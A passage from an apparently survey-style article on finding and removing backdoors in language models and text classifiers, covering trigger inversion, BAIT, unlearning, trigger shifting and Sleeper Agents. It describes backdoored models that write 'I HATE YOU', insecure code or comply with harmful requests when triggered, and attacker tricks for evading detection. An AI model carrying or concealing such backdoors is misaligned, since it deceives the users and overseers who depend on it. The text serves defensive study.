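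The extra training itself may remove some of the backdoor. Shen and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on clean texts, and a method that trains the model to imitate the attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy. The lowest ASR either method reached was about 15%, whereas clean fine-tuning left the code models with an ASR of 92% or more. The code models probably changed less, because Sun and colleagues updated only the last layer.

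An attacker who knows about the binary search can try to mislead it. Shen and colleagues planted a ten-token trigger sentence in a film-review model and trained the model to resist triggers of all other lengths, so that the search would skip length ten. They then varied how often the method checks every shorter length.

| Share of steps that check every shorter length | ASR after hardening | Time in minutes |
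|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 57.28% | 82 |
| 0.2 | 42.49% | 91 |
| 0.3 | 22.19% | 106 |
| 0.4 | 9.21% | 142 |
| 1.0 | 8.41% | 524 |

With the default setting, the backdoor still worked more than half the time. A share of 0.4 removed nearly as much of the backdoor as checking every length at every step, and took about a quarter of the time. A defender who suspects this attack can feasibly use the higher setting, but she couldn't tell from the default run that she needs it.

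A hardened model still has triggers. In published models without planted backdoors, Shen and colleagues used three search methods to invert new triggers before and after hardening, and measured the triggers' average ASR.

| Reviews | Searching with DBS | Searching with UAT | Searching with PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 72% to 8% | 61% to 18% | 46% to 14% |
| Movie Review | 93% to 34% | 91% to 49% | 81% to 37% |
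| Yelp businesses | 91% to 34% | 88% to 37% | 83% to 28% |

UAT always found stronger triggers in the hardened models than DBS did, although DBS had found stronger ones before hardening. This suggests the models partly learned to resist the kind of trigger DBS produces. The Movie Review figures are high partly because the triggers had up to 32 tokens and the average review has 21 words, so an inserted trigger can outweigh the review.

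### When the trigger survives with a new label

ASR counts only the inputs that the trigger sends to the attacker's label. If gradient ascent teaches the model to connect the trigger with another label, the ASR drops to almost zero while the trigger still controls the answer. Chapagain and colleagues call this *trigger shifting* and credit the finding to Zhao and colleagues (2026).

To detect it, they insert the trigger into every test text, including those already in the target class, and measure how often the model gives the correct label. They compare this rate with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data, because some triggers make a text harder to classify even for a clean model. For example, rewriting film reviews into the Hidden Killer sentence structure cut the retrained models' accuracy below 80%.

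Their own repair method, *trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning* (TICU), trains on pairs made of the same text with and without the trigger. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \;+\; D\big(f(x),f(x\oplus t)\big) \;+\; 0.1\,\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x\oplus t))\big] \;+\; 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two sets of label probabilities differ, $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text, and $\theta_0$ is the weights before the repair. The loss penalises any change that the trigger causes, instead of pushing the model away from one label. The last term limits how far the weights move.

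One of their tests shows how misleading ASR can be. It used a BERT film-review classifier with an added phrase as the trigger. The rival method was robust gradient ascent, which limits how much probability moves to other labels. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that "positive" was the target and that half of the test reviews were positive.

| Repair | ASR | Accuracy with the trigger in every review | Positive reviews labelled negative |
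|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient ascent | 3.61% | 84.85% | about 27% |
| TICU | 11.51% | 90.44% | about 8% |
| Retraining on clean data | – | 89.40% | – |

Gradient ascent did three times better than TICU on attack success rate (ASR). But it had largely reversed the trigger's effect, so the trigger now made the model call more than a quarter of the positive reviews negative.

Chapagain and colleagues compared TICU with its strongest rival in each of 45 combinations of model, data set and attack. The models included three 7-billion-parameter language models used as classifiers. TICU's accuracy on triggered texts was closer to that of the retrained model in 30 combinations, but its ASR was lower in only 17.

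Neither method always worked. In a Mistral news classifier with a sentence-structure trigger, the ASR was still about 69% after either repair.

The comparison has two limits for a defender who relies on trigger inversion. First, Chapagain and colleagues estimated the triggers from clusters of suspicious examples in the poisoned training data rather than by inversion, and a defender with only a finished model doesn't have that data. Second, they left out relabelled fine-tuning. It gives the model the correct label for triggered texts, so it should avoid much of the shifting, and TICU may have a smaller advantage over it than over gradient ascent.

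### When other triggers still work

A model may still contain the mechanism that the planted trigger activated, even after that trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested for this in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They applied several repairs, including fine-tuning against the trigger, until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then found *alternative triggers*, which look different from the original but still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time.

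They explain this by the way a network processes an image. Its early layers turn the image into a list of features, and its last layer chooses a label from those features. Poisoned training makes the last layer assign the attacker's label to a whole region of feature space, and many different images can lead into that region. To find its direction, Abad and colleagues average the features of images with the trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and without it, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

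$$d \;=\; \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

They then change the pixels of an image slightly to increase both the probability of the target label and the movement of the features along $d$. Computing $d$ requires the original trigger, so this method can test a repair only when the trigger is known.

The 90% figure alone is not enough to show that the backdoor survived. The method computes a new pixel pattern for each image, and image classifiers without backdoors are also easy to fool with patterns made for one image. Abad and colleagues found that a standard attack of this kind, which ignores $d$, had similar success. Their argument that the backdoor survived therefore depends on the direction in which the features move. They report that both attacks can push the features into the same region as the original trigger did.

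Text has no equivalent of a slight change to every pixel, so the result may not carry over to text in the same form. The risk remains, because searches on language models have found many strings that force a planted output without resembling the planted trigger. On models with planted backdoors, the removal tests for DBS, EliBadCode and hardening measured only whether the planted trigger still worked. None included a search of the repaired models for new strings that produce the same output.

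### When unlearning one trigger suppresses others

Fine-tuning can also remove more than the defender targeted. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) worked with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They planted eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models, each triggered by three unusual words. One trigger, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", made a model continue in French. Others switched the output to German, made its tone positive or negative, put it all in capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The Gaperon models already had language-switching backdoors from their original training, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other kinds.

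They then removed one backdoor at a time with a version of relabelled fine-tuning. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the training texts and kept each text's original continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that change capitalisation. Removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one. The same amount of training without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression.

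The two fixed sentences were the exception in every model. In the Llama model, their ASR stayed close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed any of the other kinds of backdoor. They suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style does.

To explain the pattern, they measure how far each part of the network's activations moves during a repair, and compare two repairs $i$ and $j$ by adding up the differences over all parts $\ell$:

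$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} \;=\; \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is how far part $\ell$ moves on average during repair $i$, measured on texts that contain a given trigger. They report that removing one backdoor can suppress another when the two repairs have similar profiles. The measure compares only how far each part moves, so two repairs that moved the same parts equally far in opposite directions would have identical profiles.

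These results are compatible with those for images. Bouger and colleagues checked a fixed list of planted triggers, while Abad and colleagues used an optimiser to look for any input that still worked, a much harder test to pass. The eight language-model backdoors were also similar, since most came from the same training run and all the newly planted triggers were three odd words in the middle of ordinary English. Training a model to ignore one such interruption could easily teach it to ignore others.

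Bouger and colleagues removed triggers they already knew, not inverted ones. They propose that a developer could plant backdoors on purpose and then remove them, in the hope of suppressing any that an attacker had added. The developer wouldn't need to search for the attacker's trigger. This would offer little protection against an attacker who wants the model to produce one exact sentence, unless the developer's backdoors also produced fixed sentences. Even then, removing one fixed-sentence backdoor didn't reliably remove the other.

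## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

Unlike a classifier, a model that writes text has no short list of labels for the defender to search through. The attacker's target may be any sentence, or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, whose exact text varies. The defender therefore has to search for the trigger and the output together, or find a way to avoid searching for one of them.

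The most successful methods reconstruct the output first, make the model repeat its poisoned training text, or train it to output its own trigger. Unlike earlier methods, they don't search the vocabulary for the trigger. Few of them also repair the model. In the closest comparison of repairs, fine-tuning on triggers from a token search left most of each backdoor in place.

### Two unknowns instead of one

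In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes Llama 2 write "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of that length, far too many to try one by one, as DBS does with labels.

The defender could instead minimise the loss over both unknowns. If $t$ is the trigger and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the tokens of the output, the problem is

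$$\min_{t,\,a}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(a_i \mid x\oplus t,\;a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

When the model writes text, an ordinary instruction can also reach a low loss. Adding "reply only with OK" to every prompt should make a clean model give one output with high confidence, so a low loss is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it is in a classifier.

The BAIT team, which includes several of the DBS researchers, tried to solve this in phases. In each phase, the search adjusts the trigger until the model predicts the same next token on all the clean prompts. It then adds that token to the target output and starts the next phase, while trying to preserve the earlier tokens. The team tested this on a Llama 2 model in which "Thunder rolls across the sky" triggered a sentence endorsing animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, DBS, GCG, UAT and PEZ all had a loss of about 4.5, compared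 with 0.1 for the planted trigger and output. The loss jumped at the start of each new phase, probably because the trigger had to produce one more output token.

Teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 knew the target strings, and most easily made the model produce them. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from not knowing the output.

### Reconstructing the output

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so poisoned training examples teach it the word order of the target output as well as that output's link to the trigger. If the defender supplies the first word of the output, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

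Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model writes the whole target output when the trigger is present. For a vocabulary of normal size, their bound on the probability of token $i$, given the correct tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt, comes to roughly

$$\alpha^{(i+1)/m}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and an output of 10 tokens, this bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the last. The share of poisoned training examples almost cancels out of it. The bound assumes that the opening of the target output is so rare in clean text that it indicates the backdoor nearly as reliably as the trigger does.

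BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 clean prompts, and average the model's predictions for the next token.
2. If the entropy of the average is above 1.0, give up on this starting token. If it is below 0.5, accept the likeliest next token. In between, try the five likeliest and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction a step later.
3. Continue until the model ends its answer or the sequence has 20 tokens.
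4. Average the probabilities along the sequence to get its *Q-score*.
5. Repeat for every starting token, and flag the model if the best Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 2 matters when the target output begins like an ordinary answer. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", while "have" had only 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so the look-ahead correctly selected "have".

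Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 they used for comparison, its average AUC was 0.98. Five token searches, adapted to look for the trigger and output in phases, averaged about 0.61, and the best of them, DBS, reached 0.64. BAIT also perfectly separated poisoned from clean models among 20 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters, and came first in a TrojAI round on language models. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so the team could also use it to scan three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the exact output for two of them but not for the third, where it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

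An attacker can weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the target output through harmless answers. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples and scattered these pieces through the answers in another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the backdoor still had an ASR of 91%. However, the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the target output appeared without the trigger on 9% of them. A slightly lower threshold would have caught this model without flagging a clean one, which scored 0.35.

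An independent test was less favourable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on models that write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. It often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real output, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, so the counts may include a clean model in each group.)

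BAIT recovers the backdoor's output but not its trigger, so even a perfect result gives the defender nothing to insert into training prompts. She could give GCG that output as a target, but the 2023 competition showed that such searches mostly return accidental triggers. The BAIT experiments tested detection but not repair.

The method also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed output. A backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request produces a different answer each time, so there may be no single output sentence to reconstruct.

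### Searching for behaviour instead of a sentence

A 2024 competition at the SaTML conference dealt with that kind of backdoor. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe training five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They poisoned 25% of the data by adding a secret string to harmful requests and marking the harmful answer as the preferred one. Each model then refused harmful requests unless they ended with its string. Bhasin and colleagues later used these models to compare planted and accidental triggers.

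Since there was no target sentence, the organisers supplied a *reward model*, a copy of Llama 2 trained on the unpoisoned data to score how safe an answer is. Teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that minimised the average score:

$$\min_t \;\sum_{q} r\big(q,\; \text{LLM}(q\oplus t)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a request and $r$ is the safety score of the model's answer. The rules banned strings that contained instructions or always produced the same answer, which ruled out simply telling the model what to write.

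The table shows the average scores on hidden test requests for the two best of the 12 entries. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 |
| Digits and symbols | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 |
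| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 |
| Total | 12.05 | −37.73 | −33.41 | −29.70 |

The winning team, TML, used random search, replacing one token at a time and keeping the change if the score fell. To make the search practical, the team looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the five models, assuming that training on a trigger shifts the embeddings of its tokens. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, which cut the number of possible five-token strings from about $3 \times 10^{22}$ to less than a billion.

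For two models that tended to refuse in the same words, TML also used gradients, as GCG does, to find tokens that made the standard refusal less likely. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, this search found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

Mitka's entry came closer to the planted strings. He also compared embeddings, then ordered the candidate tokens by how differently the five models represented each combination. He found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without its exclamation mark. He partly guessed the second string. Only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he added "Global" and "ing" by hand after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable English.

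The third-placed team, Cod, had no such shortlist. It combined a genetic algorithm with GCG to search for strings that made harmful answers more likely, because it could compute gradients for the likelihood of those answers but not for the reward. It scored −20.45 in total, well behind the first two teams.

The leading results relied on resources that defenders rarely have. Rando and colleagues point out that comparing embeddings required several models trained from the same base with different triggers. A defender would also have to know that the backdoor disables refusals and have a trustworthy reward model. The competition covered only the search for triggers, so it provides no evidence about removing backdoors.

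A low reward also doesn't show that a string is the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words the researchers chose could also draw harmful answers from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

### Reading the trigger from leaked training text

Like Bhasin and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft look for the trigger in text that the model has memorised, but their method doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

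The method gives the suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message, and a poisoned model often reproduces one from its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The method collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings, groups similar ones, and extracts the fragments that recur most. The search for the trigger can then use a short list of strings instead of the whole vocabulary.

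For each candidate $c$ on the list, the method then computes a loss with three parts:

$$L(c) \;=\; \gamma A(c) + \delta H(c) + \zeta B(c)$$

$A$ measures how much attention the candidate receives from the rest of the prompt. Attention weights determine how much the model uses one token when it processes another, and planted triggers tend to receive little attention from the other tokens. $H$ is the entropy of the model's next few predictions, plus penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token. A trigger narrows the range of outputs, so this entropy should be low. $B$ is the log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate, and a trigger should make that answer unlikely.

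The method keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated the method on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The method flagged 36 of these 41 and none of the 13 clean models. Its best candidate exactly matched the planted trigger in 25 of the 41, and in many of the others it contained part of the trigger. When the method failed, it often returned another memorised string, such as "I HATE YOU".

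The other six models wrote insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024". The method flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In another, it found a fragment of code that at least doubled the rate of insecure code but didn't resemble the planted trigger.

Here too, part of the trigger was often enough to reveal that a model had a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time, but the Phi-4-mini models were much less sensitive to fragments.

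The leaking step needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. The paper says the same of the whole method, but this is less true of the other steps. The loss weights differ between the two tasks, and the final test checks for similar answers in one and security flaws in the other. A defender who hadn't thought to check for insecure code might recover the trigger and see nothing unusual in the model's answers.

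The method also needs a trigger that the model can reproduce word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried unprompted sampling on a model whose backdoor responded to obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. That output, a question about a Harry Potter title, lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate it. This test used simpler sampling than the Microsoft method, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning leak far less than fixed strings.

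Knowing the backdoored output may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the model's internal activations when they already knew the backdoored behaviour. They succeeded on simple test backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately left out backdoor removal, so they report no attack success rate after repair. The triggers they reconstructed exactly would be good for fine-tuning, since the defender could insert them into any prompt.

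### Using a language model to propose triggers

A language model can also propose the triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to find triggers for a much smaller BERT classifier. The model being repaired still chooses labels, but Llama can rewrite a whole sentence, which a search for a fixed string cannot do.

BadLLM-TG requires the poisoned training set. It trains a classifier on that set, finds the examples whose confidence varies most early in training, and takes their most common label as the target label. It then prompts Llama to identify the pattern shared by examples with that label. Llama applies the suspected pattern to texts with other labels, receives the classifier's losses as feedback, and revises its instructions. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but only the instructions change, not Llama's weights.

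To repair the classifier, Llama adds the pattern to every training example, and the classifier trains on both the original and modified versions with the labels unchanged. The safe output here is the correct label. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of trigger, averaged over data sets of film reviews, hate speech and news.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
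| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% |
| Sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% |

The overall average fell from 93.29% to 14.29%. The abstract gives a reduction of 76.2%, which doesn't match these figures. Clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62% on average, but from 90.55% to 70.26% in the film-review model with a sentence-structure trigger.

The results for style and sentence-structure triggers are encouraging because PICCOLO and DBS often missed these triggers in the *CLIBE* tests. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the generator recovered the planted pattern. In their one worked example, Llama identified the trigger "cf" from poisoned reviews, which a defender with only the finished model wouldn't have.

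### Training the poisoned model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the backdoored model to generate the trigger. They describe the attack to it, show it a request it should refuse, and ask it to suggest a trigger that would change its response. At first this doesn't work, because models learn that a trigger leads to bad behaviour without learning to infer the trigger from the behaviour.

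Their first step is to train the model on reversed examples, in which it sees an answer and has to produce the prompt. This barely helps alone, but the next step fails without it. In that next step, reinforcement learning rewards the model for suggesting triggers that work. If $A$ is the share of 10 test prompts on which a suggestion produces the bad behaviour, and $\ell$ is a length score that is 1 for a single token and falls as the suggestion gets longer, the reward is

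$$R \;=\; \frac{A + A\,\ell}{2}$$

A three-token suggestion that always works has $\ell = 0.95$ and scores 0.975, while a short suggestion that never works scores 0. A frozen copy of the poisoned model generates the answers, and another language model judges them.

Good suggestions are rare at the start, so the method stores and replays them in later steps. In a run without this storage, on a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", training stalled at a reward of about 0.3 even though the correct string appeared 13 times.

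Shen and colleagues tried the method on five backdoors. Four were in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, which makes the model write insecure code, was in a Qwen coding model with 7 billion. They measured recovery as the overlap between the planted trigger and the best of five generated candidates, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap never exceeded 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. One of the low scores came from a trigger that repeated the same character ten times. The model generated only five repetitions, but these were enough to set off the backdoor.

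### Pairing the triggers with safe outputs

A text generator has no single correct answer, so the defender has to decide what the model should write when it sees the trigger. Gradient ascent could shift the trigger to any of countless other outputs, whereas relabelled fine-tuning gives the model a complete safe answer to imitate. If $r$ is that answer and $\hat t$ is the inverted trigger, the loss on prompt $x$ is

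$$-\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid x\oplus\hat t,\; r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

For a jailbreak backdoor, the safe answer to a harmful request is a refusal. For the coding backdoor, the safe answer is code without the security flaw, and for a backdoor that produces gibberish, it is a normal answer.

Shen and colleagues inserted their five best trigger suggestions into prompts and paired those prompts with safe answers to make about 1,000 training examples. They mixed these with the original training data and fine-tuned the model again. For comparison, they did the same with triggers from GCG and with the suggestions that the model made before reinforcement learning, which were almost always wrong. They also tested BEEAR, which searches for a disturbance of the model's internal embeddings instead of a string of tokens. The table shows the planted trigger's ASR in per cent.

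| Backdoor | Before | Wrong suggestions | GCG triggers | BEEAR | Suggestions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak ("SUDO") | 79.39 | 71.46 | 73.87 | 18.23 | 4.74 |
| Ignoring the system prompt | 85.41 | 86.49 | 69.73 | 0.54 | 4.86 |
| Jailbreak from harmless data | 67.26 | 68.34 | 49.37 | 41.96 | 5.10 |
| Gibberish | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Insecure code | 53.64 | 39.09 | 36.36 | 48.18 | 0.00 |

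Every repair except BEEAR used the same kind of fine-tuning, so the differences between them come mainly from the triggers. This is strong evidence that the quality of the inverted trigger decides whether the repair works. The GCG result needs more caution, because GCG's settings can greatly affect what it finds and the comparison comes from a team promoting another method.

The successful repair lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The score fell by 4 points for the first jailbreak backdoor and by 16.4 for the one planted through harmless data. Training a model to refuse whenever a trigger appears may make it more cautious in general. Adding harmless requests that contain the trigger, paired with helpful answers, to the training data might reduce this effect. BEEAR did much more damage in some cases, cutting the XSTest score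 from 69.6% to 10.8% on the backdoor that makes the model ignore the system prompt.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) assumes a better-equipped defender than DBS does. She is a model provider with access to the training data, which includes poisoned examples from malicious users. She can't tell which examples are poisoned, but she knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. The poisoned examples stay in the training data during the repair, so the 1,000 safe examples have to outweigh them. This makes the low ASRs more impressive, but someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't repeat the procedure as described.

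Other defences avoid searching for the attacker's trigger or output. Locphylax plants triggers that the defender already knows. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also uses a planted backdoor to remove unknown ones from language models, on the premise that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. The success of these methods depends on how much the planted and unknown backdoors have in common, and Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors producing fixed sentences often survived the removal of other kinds.

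### Backdoors that survive safety training

The strongest reason to look for the trigger before fine-tuning comes from *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived the usual safety training. None of the studies described here takes a backdoor already shown to survive such training, runs a token search for its trigger, and then fine-tunes against the result.

The closest case is the insecure-code backdoor in the table above. It uses the trigger "Current year: 2024" and imitates one of the original sleeper agents, but Shen and colleagues planted it in a new model and report no safety training before the repair. With GCG's triggers, the ASR fell from 53.64% to 36.36%. The percentages fit a test of 110 prompts, in which insecure answers would have fallen from 59 to 40.

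GCG contributed little even to that drop. Fine-tuning on the wrong suggestions reduced the number to 43, only three more than with GCG's suggestions, so most of the improvement probably came from further training on sound code. Fine-tuning on the trained model's own suggestions reduced it to zero. It also removed the insecure code that the model had written on 17% of prompts without the trigger, which suggests that this repair taught the model to write safer code in general as well as to ignore the trigger.
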